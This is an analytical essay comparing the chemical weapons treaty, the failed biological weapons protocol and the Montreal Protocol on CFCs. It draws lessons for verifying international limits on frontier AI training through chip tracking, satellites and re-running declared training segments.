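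If the United States had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a German ink manufacturer that used thiodiglycol would have had to find a supplier in a country that had joined. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that its members could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports. That was only about 1 percent of the industry's foreign sales, but some companies would have lost a much larger share. Companies with factories in Europe would also have faced inspections there whatever the Senate decided.

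### The Senate fight of 1997

Bush signed the convention in January 1993, a week before he left office, and Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. A vote planned for September 1996 fell through after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against the treaty. In early 1997 Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, was refusing to allow a vote on it. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US CWC Debate Intensifies as Entry-Into-Force Deadline Nears* (1997) quotes him telling a conservative conference on 8 March that he had sent Clinton's officials "a long list of changes" and would not agree to ratification without them.

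Clinton was short of time, because the convention would come into force on 29 April with or without the United States. If the Senate had not approved it by then, American officials would have had no vote in setting up the OPCW, and Americans could not have served as inspectors.

Opponents mainly argued that the treaty would disarm the wrong countries. Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea had not signed, and Iran, which had, might cheat. Inspectors could easily miss a small workshop. Critics also feared that searches of private companies without a warrant would violate the US Constitution, and that clauses encouraging trade and shared defences against gas would help hostile governments. Three former defence secretaries testified against ratification. The day before the vote, the Heritage Foundation published *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Moore, 1997), which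 accused the administration of putting "immense pressure on the Senate leadership".

The critics were right that inspectors could miss a small workshop, and the administration did not claim that they would find every violation. The critics' argument that the treaty would disarm the wrong countries was weaker, because American law already required the army to destroy nearly all its chemical weapons. By staying out, the United States would have given up the inspections without keeping a deterrent.

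In negotiations with the Senate, the White House accepted 28 conditions, including search warrants for inspectors when a company refused consent, a ban on sending samples abroad for analysis, and limits on American payments to the OPCW. Six days before the vote, the administration announced that it would merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, already weakened after SALT I, into the State Department, as Helms had wanted for years. On the day of the vote, Clinton promised the majority leader, Trent Lott, that he would withdraw from the convention if other members used its trade clauses to spread chemical weapons.

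Helms also got to write the resolution the Senate voted on. It had 33 conditions, according to the Arms Control Association, and the last five would have prevented Clinton from completing ratification. One of them required Russia to ratify first. But the deal that released the treaty from Helms's committee let the Senate vote on removing each of the five, and the Senate removed them all.

Dole changed his mind on 23 April. The next day the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with 29 Republicans and all 45 Democrats in favour. A supporter quoted in the Congressional Record said that every living chairman of the Joint Chiefs from the past 20 years wanted ratification. He also contrasted Clinton's willingness to bargain with Woodrow Wilson's refusal in 1919. Clinton (1997) wrote in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the conditions covered "virtually every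 issue of interest and concern".

Some of these concessions weakened the inspections. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty lets the president refuse any inspection he thinks may threaten national security. The treaty gives him no such right, and other governments could now claim it too. American companies also had no routine inspections until 2000, three years after the treaty took effect.

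### Violations, and the inspection nobody requests

By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, 16 years after the original deadline. The worst violations have involved weapons that governments did not declare, or chemicals too common to ban.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use both sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is not on the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals because water companies and many other industries need it, but using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty. In 2017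 Russia vetoed an extension of a joint UN-OPCW investigation. In April 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, the main penalty that Wasil and colleagues record. After Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors return. The OPCW thought there might be more than 100 sites to examine.

Britain and other Western governments also accuse Russia of using Novichok nerve agents against a former spy in Salisbury in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both accusations. Soviet chemists had developed these agents decades earlier, but members did not add them to Schedule 1 until 2019.

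No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even over Syria, and none is known to have done so since. The accuser might have to reveal how it learned of a site, and a government with five days' warning might move the evidence. If inspectors then found nothing, the accused would claim to have proved its innocence. The accused could also request an inspection in return. Members have preferred fact-finding missions and private consultations, which carry less risk for the accuser. The right to a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but only if governments believe someone would use it.

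### The biological protocol, 1995–2001

The agreement on chemical inspections encouraged governments to seek the same for biological weapons. Ward, the deputy head of the US delegation until February 2001, recalls that the first Bush administration had blocked such talks in 1991 because it thought no international body could verify compliance with the ban. Clinton's officials shared that doubt but thought more openness might deter cheating even if it could not prove compliance. In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to write a protocol, an additional agreement binding any state that joined it.

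Under the plan, governments would declare their most relevant facilities, inspectors would visit some of them, and any member could request an investigation of a suspected violation. Supporters wanted to make governments less confident that they could hide a weapons programme, while protecting legitimate secrets.

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, and its mandate included topics that some members had insisted on before they would start. Russia wanted one of these, definitions, and proposed amounts of each germ that a laboratory could hold without suspicion. But Ward points out that a small starter culture can grow into a large stock within days, so a limit on quantity would have protected any programme that kept its stocks small until it needed them. Russia also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors, who had exposed the Soviet programme, and it opposed investigating suspicious outbreaks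 of disease. When American delegates mentioned Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation repeated the story about tainted meat, despite Yeltsin's admission.

Developing countries wanted technology and an end to export controls. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to dismantle the Australia Group, in which mostly Western governments coordinate restrictions on exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Under their proposal, an exporter would have to sell if the buyer promised peaceful use. A government that refused would have to defend its decision before a panel, and might have to reveal its intelligence sources to win its case. In 1999 the developing countries also proposed cutting inspection visits in any year when requests for technical help exceeded the plan. Some governments had legitimate development aims, but Ward suspected that Iran wanted equipment for weapons.

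American agencies were divided between two plans. One group wanted something close to the chemical convention, with broad declarations, random visits and a large organisation. The other thought biology was too different and wanted limited declarations, a small staff and strong investigations of suspected violations. From 1995 to 2000 the American position moved slowly from the second plan towards a mixture of the two. The European Union kept asking for the full chemical model, partly in the hope that the model's supporters in Washington would win. Western governments therefore spent much of their time arguing with one another.

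### The drug companies' objections

The American drug industry said it supported the ban and offered technical help. Its trade association, PhRMA, whose members had developed more than 90 percent of new medicines, worried about commercial secrets, damage to companies' reputations and expensive regulation. It wanted the system to presume a company innocent.

The drug industry opposed only some kinds of inspection. In a joint paper, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the drug makers' association, PhRMA, disagreed about visits to companies that nobody had accused of a violation. FAS thought these visits were essential, while PhRMA thought they weren't worth the risk. But both expected the protocol to include investigations of suspected violations, and both wanted managed access for every visit. The industry's preferences were therefore fairly close to the smaller protocol that some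 American agencies wanted.

The companies' concern about secrets was more than a bargaining position. A drug maker's production strain can be its most valuable asset, and anyone who took a few living cells could grow more. A competitor might even infer from the size of the company's tanks how large a market it expected. A vaccine company could also lose customers who heard that germ weapons inspectors had visited it, however innocent the reason.

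### The American rejection

In March 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Toth, proposed a 218-page compromise text, cut down from a 343-page draft full of disputed passages. On 25 July Mahley told the group that the United States would not accept the compromise, even with changes.

Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that they often moved or closed. The protocol would require governments to declare only some of them, and inspectors would visit only some of those. If a country with 10,000 such facilities declared 500, received 50 visits a year and hid its weapons programme in one of the 10,000 at random, inspectors would have a 0.5 percent chance of visiting the right one in a given year. Declaring more facilities would not raise that chance unless inspectors also made more visits.

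Although supporters did not expect random visits to find a secret laboratory by luck, they thought the visits would make it risky for a government to make weapons in its large declared plants. The government might then have to build or convert other plants, which spies or defectors could notice. Mahley did not accept that this would deter anyone. He thought most visits would take place in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

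He also thought that managed access might harm the companies it was supposed to protect. If a drug company covered some equipment during a visit, competitors or hostile governments might suggest that it was hiding a weapon, and the company might have to reveal its secrets to clear its name. Chemical companies faced the same difficulty, but they could usually answer the suspicion with a test for a listed chemical. A test at a vaccine laboratory could find anthrax without showing whether it was meant for vaccines or weapons.

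American biodefence agencies had secrets of their own. In September 2001, as the National Security Archive recounts, *New York Times* journalists published a book revealing that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant from commercially available parts. Officials considered this work defensive because it showed what an enemy could do. Full declarations would have disclosed it to other governments, which might have called it a violation.

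At a press conference, Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the American position (US State Department, 2001). He had reason to deny it, but the denial is plausible because the biodefence agencies probably would have opposed the text even without the industry's help. Still, the industry's objections made it easier for the government to defend a decision that protected programmes it did not want to discuss.

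Some American experts wanted to finish the protocol anyway. Former ambassador James Leonard told a House hearing on 10 July that, despite its flaws, "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing it (quoted in the introduction to Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*). At the same hearing, State Department official Edward Lacey focused on whether any protocol would make the ban easier to verify (Lacey (2001), written testimony). These were different standards, because a protocol might make cheating riskier, as Leonard hoped, and still leave the United States unable to determine who was complying.

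Washington also refused to endorse further talks of the same kind, the Arms Control Association reported. The Ad Hoc Group broke up on 18 August without agreeing on its final report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001). Its mandate has never formally ended. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) states that the newer talks on strengthening the convention do not replace that mandate. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system for verification.

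### Why did the two efforts end differently?

Biological weapons programs are harder to inspect than chemical ones. A few kilograms of germs can do as much damage as a far larger amount of nerve gas, and one room may be enough to produce them. Frontier AI has something in common with both. Developers train the most capable models in large facilities that are easier to find than a germ laboratory, but a thief can copy a finished model as easily as they could copy a microbe.

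But the science alone cannot explain the American decision, because European governments knew the same facts and still supported inspections. Some biological programmes have also been large enough to leave evidence. UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted it had made biological weapons. Those inspectors had much greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, so Iraq shows only that detection was possible.

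The timing of consultation may have mattered too. Chemical companies advised negotiators for more than a decade and hosted trial inspections before governments settled the text. The drug companies became closely involved only after governments had begun planning a protocol. More trials might have answered some of the drug companies' concerns, though earlier consultation would not have made a bacterial strain harder to steal. AI companies could test inspection methods in their data centres before any treaty talks begin.

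The companies' incentives probably mattered more than the timing. Chemical manufacturers could lose exports if the United States stayed out of the chemical convention. Toth's draft protocol gave drug companies no comparable reason to support it, and some developing countries wanted it to abolish export controls. A government that rejected the protocol would also remain a party to the 1972 ban on biological weapons, but a vote against the chemical convention in 1997 would have left the United States outside the chemical weapons ban, alongside Iraq and Libya.

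How much governments valued the weapons explains other parts of this history. By 1991 the United States had promised to destroy its whole chemical stockpile under a treaty, so the armed services had little left to defend. In 2001 the country had no biological weapons to protect, though it did have secret defensive work. Russia's demands make more sense if it was still protecting an offensive programme, as Ward suspected.

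A different administration might still have kept the talks going. CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact* noted at the time that George W. Bush's government was also rejecting initiatives on climate change and the small arms trade. Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia and China opposed investigations of disease outbreaks, Iran would not accept a protocol that left export controls unchanged, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse investigations on national security grounds, much like the one Congress had given the president in 1998.

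Ward had worked for the delegation that others blamed for the failure, but he gives good evidence that the talks were in trouble by May 2001, when China, Iran and Pakistan joined a statement asking to return to the old draft. However, Iran and China had also made difficult demands near the end of the talks on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, and both sets of talks produced a treaty. Because the United States rejected the text in July, Iran and China never had to show which demands they would have dropped.

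## The Montreal Protocol and the makers of CFCs

The chemical companies that supported the ban on poison gas had hardly any poison gas business to lose. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by contrast, were selling about a billion dollars' worth a year when they accepted a limit on them and later a ban. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set the limit. It is a binding agreement to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it.

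### The hypothesis of 1974

CFCs do not burn or corrode metal, they are only slightly toxic, and they were cheap to make. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and cars, propel sprays, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards. DuPont, the largest producer, owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. Nothing breaks them down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

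*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont and other firms put $3–5 million into academic studies while DuPont urged Congress to wait two or three years. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. About two weeks after it advertised that promise in 1975, a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace pamphlet.

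Consumers reacted faster than governments. Johnson Wax and other household brands dropped CFC sprays in 1975, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. European governments rejected the American approach, and American producers were left with too many factories and low prices. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits, and producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist them. The pressure then eased, as Ronald Reagan's administration disliked regulation and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont, which had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*), stopped funding them.

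### Why the industry changed its position

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40 percent below its level in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it.

On 16 September 1986 the Alliance gave up its total opposition to controls. It asked the American government to work with other countries on "a reasonable global limit on the future rate of growth" of CFC capacity. DuPont had reached a similar view that summer but let the Alliance speak first. Neither was yet offering to cut production. In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would end CFC production. DuPont said it had based the decision on the science, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody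 had discussed the financial effects that week.

Science explains the timing of the second decision better than it explains that of the first. Benedick (2005), who led the American delegation, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the evidence was still weak during the negotiations. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions. Apart from the discovery of the ozone hole, only the forecast of production had changed by 1986. DuPont's own scientists found that CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol business, and that continued growth would seriously damage the ozone layer.

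Fear of domestic law explains more. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health. When the agency failed to act, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued it and won a settlement that set a deadline for a decision. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts that the administration knew that without a treaty, only American companies would have to give up CFCs. A DuPont manager and the Alliance's director both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry moved first. In Putnam's terms, the alternative to an agreement had become worse for the companies, so they could accept a wider range of agreements.

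Maxwell and Briscoe give most weight to profit. They think diplomats oversimplified the story afterwards by crediting a new environmental awareness, as did companies by saying they had merely followed the science. By the 1980s, the main CFCs earned little. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the engineering skill to make them. If sales volume fell to 40 percent of its old level at five times the price, revenue would double. Other explanations fit less well. Some observers thought DuPont's patents were running out, but Brigitte Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates their expiry to the 1940s. She also finds that the same management was in charge before and after the change of strategy.

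The threat of regulation must have come before the prospect of profit. DuPont had known of possible substitutes since the late 1970s but had dropped them because customers would not pay more while CFCs were on sale. The substitutes became a promising business only once governments seemed likely to restrict CFCs. The ozone hole made restrictions likely, and because of the lawsuit, the United States was likely to impose them first. The profits were also less certain than DuPont had hoped. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning without waiting for DuPont's new solvent, and in 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes.

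### The dispute in the Reagan administration

The State Department and the EPA first sought a 95 percent cut in world CFC production, and Suzanne Butcher, a State Department official, drafted instructions for American embassies to promote it, according to ADST. By April 1987, under pressure from other senior officials, the Americans were asking for 50 percent, according to a chronology by NJIT, a New Jersey university.

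Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, which worked through the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese. The White House budget and science offices and the Commerce Department supported him. They questioned the science again and resisted any cut beyond the first 20 percent. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) publishes the documents, including a warning from a White House fellow that the administration might find itself allied with Germany's Green Party.

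Some of the opponents also asked for more than they expected to get. Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, told his superiors that Interior and the science office were calling for mandatory verification, weighted voting and near-universal membership "as part of their effort to prevent agreement". He wanted all three himself, but not as conditions for American membership. He was a party to the dispute, so his account of their motives calls for some caution, but the demands do resemble the American insistence on inspections "anywhere" in the first INF talks.

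Then Hodel's position leaked. He had suggested in a meeting that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. In BackStory's *Saving the Ozone Layer*, NRDC lawyer David Doniger says that someone who had been at the meeting telephoned him, and he called reporters. Hodel retreated and called the idea only one of several options, according to TIME's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan*. The leak embarrassed the agreement's leading opponent, although leaks usually help those who want to stop an agreement.

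Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Meese on 1 June that retreat would damage American credibility and might lead to the worst outcome for American industry, controls on American companies alone. He said industry could absorb the first 20 percent cut with products it already had. A few days later the Senate voted 80 to 2 for an automatic cut of at least half.

The president's Council of Economic Advisers (1987) also supported the treaty. It admitted that it had been sceptical at first, and compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. But it calculated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the cost. The estimates ran to the year 2165 and were very uncertain, but the case for these measures would have been strong even with a tenfold error. The further 30 percent cut, over which the agencies fought hardest, would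 save another 78,700 lives, only 8 percent as many.

Reagan had to choose among three versions of that second cut, which the Domestic Policy Council set out in its June memorandum:

| Option for the further 30 percent cut | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Automatic, unless two-thirds of the parties vote to reverse it | State, EPA |
| Only if a majority of the parties vote for it | Defense, Energy, Justice, Health, the trade representative, the Council on Environmental Quality |
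| No cut scheduled | Interior, Commerce, the science office |

With 30 parties, 11 votes could preserve an automatic cut, while starting a cut under the second option would take 16. An automatic cut also gave companies a date to plan for, and EPA head Lee Thomas argued that a firm schedule would give them a strong incentive to develop substitutes.

Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled the first option and every other position that State and the EPA supported. Benedick credits Shultz's intervention behind the scenes. The National Security Archive also credits the economists' study, which it thinks earlier accounts underrated, and points out that the Iran–Contra hearings had weakened the administration's conservatives. It still finds the change somewhat mysterious. Hodel received no known side payment. The White House kept the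 decision quiet, perhaps to spare him further embarrassment.

Reagan's instructions, which the White House (1987) issued on 25 June, required ratification by well over half of the major producing and consuming countries before the treaty took effect. In September the Americans returned to one of the opponents' themes. According to a Los Angeles Times (1987) editorial, they suddenly asked for a threshold that would have let any large producer block the treaty, in order to protect American companies from competitors outside it. The final text required ratification by eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption.

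The European Community had been the main foreign opponent of cuts. Benedick says that company executives sat on European delegations, and that his team once came across an official instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. By May 1987 the Europeans had accepted a 20 percent cut and agreed to consider a further 30 percent. DuPont supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage.

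### How the treaty works

The protocol froze each country's consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then required cuts of 20 percent from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years longer. For halons, which put out fires in aircraft and computer rooms, the protocol required only a freeze. Some American agencies had preferred this because halons had defence uses. The Pentagon had also wanted to exempt CFC-113, a solvent for which it had no substitute, from the 20 percent cut. The protocol did not exempt it, but it limited each country's total, weighting each chemical by the ozone it destroys, so a government could keep using CFC-113 by cutting other CFCs further.

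Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. From 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30, including 20 to non-parties, would have a consumption of 80 tonnes before the change and 100 after it. To keep selling to non-parties, it would have to cut its domestic use by 20 tonnes. Parties also had to stop buying CFCs from non-parties, and later products that contained them. A country that made refrigerators for export could therefore lose most of its foreign customers by not joining. Non-parties that obeyed the limits and reported their data could be exempted from the trade bans.

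Expert panels review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the schedule for any listed chemical. Under the 1987 rules, if they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could adopt the change, provided it accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the listed chemicals. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification, so an American president need not go back to the Senate. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which each country must ratify.

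In London in June 1990 the parties used these procedures to set a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and industrialised countries later moved their own deadline up to the end of 1995. Developing countries had objected to the cost. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution", and the industrialised countries did consume more than 80 percent of CFCs. The parties therefore created a fund, initially of up to $240 million over three years, to pay the extra costs of switching. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund served the same purpose for reluctant governments as side payments do for domestic opponents. Governments also rejected compulsory licensing of the new technology, which DuPont and its competitors had feared.

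Richard Smith (2010), an American diplomat, gives more credit to the process that the protocol started than to the 1987 agreement itself. Falkner agrees that the later revisions mattered but thinks accounts centred on governments overlook how companies set the pace of those revisions. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they depended on companies to tell them how fast a phase-out could go. Companies that used CFCs also had some of that knowledge, and the electronics firms showed that producers were sometimes wrong about which substitutes customers needed.

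### The fall in production

According to governments' own reports, world consumption of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001. Because imports and exports cancel out worldwide, production also fell by about 90 percent. Developing countries were due to phase out CFCs by 2010. The protocol's parties now control more than 90 chemicals, up from eight, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover within decades.

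The treaty has no permanent inspection body, but scientists can check what governments report against atmospheric measurements. In 2018 they found that CFC-11 emissions were rising even though production should have ended. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* describes evidence that pointed to illicit manufacture in China.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and economic help for poorer countries. This overstates the consensus in 1987, when governments acted on a theory that was still disputed. Their willingness to do so is somewhat encouraging for AI, whose worst dangers are also still predictions, although the ozone hole had already been observed, and people found that easier to fear than a prediction.

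Frontier AI is harder to replace with a safer substitute than CFCs were. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes an international body for advanced AI, cites the move from CFCs to safer chemicals as a precedent. But refrigerator buyers do not care which gas does the cooling, whereas buyers of frontier models want the same capability that makes the models dangerous. Narrower systems could replace frontier models for some tasks, but developers have no obvious reason to expect higher profits from them. The closest counterpart to DuPont might be a company with better safety methods than its rivals, which could gain from strict tests.

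CFCs also had modest strategic value. An army that gave them up lost a solvent and some fire extinguishers, and nobody expected the last country with CFCs to dominate the others. Even so, the Pentagon asked for an exemption. Trade penalties strong enough to persuade a country that exports refrigerators to join would probably not persuade a government that believes frontier AI will decide its military position.

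A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a few now train frontier models. But the large chemical producers could all expect a share of the market for substitutes, whereas a limit on frontier AI might mainly protect the leading company.

The threat of national law may be easier to reproduce. American companies wanted a treaty in 1987 partly because a statute and a court deadline were about to bind them alone. No American statute now requires an agency to limit frontier AI. If Congress passed one, the companies it covered would have a similar reason to want foreign rivals under the same rules. But they could also lobby to repeal the statute by arguing that China was catching up.

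## Verifying a limit on AI training

In 2018 scientists could tell from air measurements that somebody was still making CFC-11. Training an AI model leaves nothing in the air for other countries to detect, so governments would have to track the chips used for training. Researchers have described in some detail how governments might do this, but nobody has yet built or tested much of the equipment.

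Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute. Any undeclared run of that size would be a violation. The agreement would not stop either country from training a model, but each would have warning of what the other is building.

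Daley thinks a duty to declare could suit both governments if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government in the lead that did expect this would have little reason to warn its rival, and Donald Trump's remarks about winning suggest that he may see AI this way. Verification cannot change that expectation, but a ceiling on training would need much the same checks as a duty to declare, so the example is useful for both.

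### What a large training run needs

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 is a more realistic figure. The run then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish in 100 days with 29,000 chips, or in 50 days with 58,000. With 1,000 chips it would need almost eight years.

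Most verification proposals focus on chips for this reason. Algorithms and data are also essential, but anyone can copy them onto a drive. A training run of this size needs a building full of expensive equipment and about 29 megawatts of electricity, including cooling.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: watching the chips that governments know about, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. They reviewed eight proposals for agreements on AI and found that most of the attention had gone to the first task, but they expect the third to fail first.

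New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An international registry could list each chip when it leaves the factory and record which data centre receives it. The registry would also have to cover China's growing chip industry, so the Chinese government would have to let outsiders count what its factories produce.

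Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could do better. But even if governments accounted for 99 percent of the 20.2 million chips, the missing 202,000 would be enough for seven simultaneous training runs like the one in the example.

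Some of the missing chips are probably in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s there. A complete Chinese declaration would have to include these chips, and so might reveal how Chinese companies got around American export controls. Beijing would presumably want Washington to promise not to use the declaration to shut down China's suppliers.

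Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The table below shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to complete the example run. The third column assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the last column gives Scher and colleagues' ratings.

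| Hidden chips at one site | Time for 10^26 FLOP now | Time for the same capability in three years | Satellites and aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 1 day | very useful |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 11 days | very useful |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 107 days | somewhat useful |
| 100 | 79 years | 3 years | no use |

At present, most sites that satellites might miss are too small to matter. Within three years, a site of 1,000 chips could complete a training run large enough to matter in a few months.

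Inspectors could also visit sites that use a lot of electricity for some other stated purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest checking every aluminium smelter for hidden chips. For smaller sites, governments would depend on spies, sales records and whistleblowers. Building a secret data centre takes engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. But the Soviet germ weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its very large workforce.

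### Checking the declared runs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. In Daley's example, national laws would make AI companies and cloud providers keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare the records with the chip counts and could ask to visit a site if the two did not match.

Inspectors could test the records by repeating part of the training. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model during training. The inspectors choose a saved copy at random, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Suppose a developer divides its run into 1,000 segments and falsifies the records of 50. If the inspectors re-run 50 segments, they have a 93 percent chance of picking at least one of the falsified ones, using 5 percent of the computation of the original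 run.

A cheat might design code and data to pass this kind of partial check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists this among the unsolved problems. The inspectors would also need their own small cluster of chips that both governments trusted.

Re-running a declared segment cannot reveal work that the developer left out of its records. Inspectors would look for such work by comparing what the developer declared with what the chips could have done. If a data centre with 29,000 chips declared 60 days of computing in a 100-day period, they would ask what it had done for the other 40. Power meters would help, since idle chips use less electricity. Devices on the network cables could also record what the chips send to one another, and this traffic would have to match the declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without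 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to analyse the recordings.

Chips could also keep protected records of their own activity, and some already have security features that would help. These records would give the most precise evidence, but each government would need to trust the other's suppliers. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study, that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese officials would therefore have to believe that Nvidia had hidden nothing in its chips, and American officials the same of Huawei.

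The proposed tools differ widely in how soon governments could use them:

| Tool | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | needs no new technology for new chips | misses hidden and smuggled chips |
| Satellites and electricity data | usable now | unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Network devices and power meters | a few months to build, by the Oxford estimate | RAND still lists unsolved technical problems |
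| Partial re-running | worked out on paper | open to spoofing, and needs trusted chips |
| Secure chips | some features exist, but strong versions may take two to five years | hard to prove free of hidden functions |
| Resident inspectors | familiar from earlier treaties | cannot see what a chip is computing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | usable now | depend on how loyal or frightened the staff are |

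Baker and colleagues recommend combining several largely independent methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. But they expect a determined government could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Speed matters as much as accuracy. A government could finish the run in the example within 100 days, so a registry that members update every three months might reveal it only at the end, when it may be too late to undo the result. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the largest open models fit into about one terabyte, which anyone can copy onto an ordinary hard drive, and that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. No inspector could confirm that a model's owner had deleted every copy.

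### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A fixed threshold limits capability less as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 29,000 chips for 100 days would take about 9,600 chips a year later, just below what satellites can reliably find. After two years it would take about 3,200. The rate is uncertain, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times, about 480 chips would be enough after one year.

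This is a more serious problem for a ban than for a duty to declare. If the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous ability, a small run that produces it is as dangerous as a large one. A fixed threshold would work for longer if the aim is to warn a rival about the most advanced models, because the biggest runs also benefit from better algorithms and would probably still produce the strongest models.

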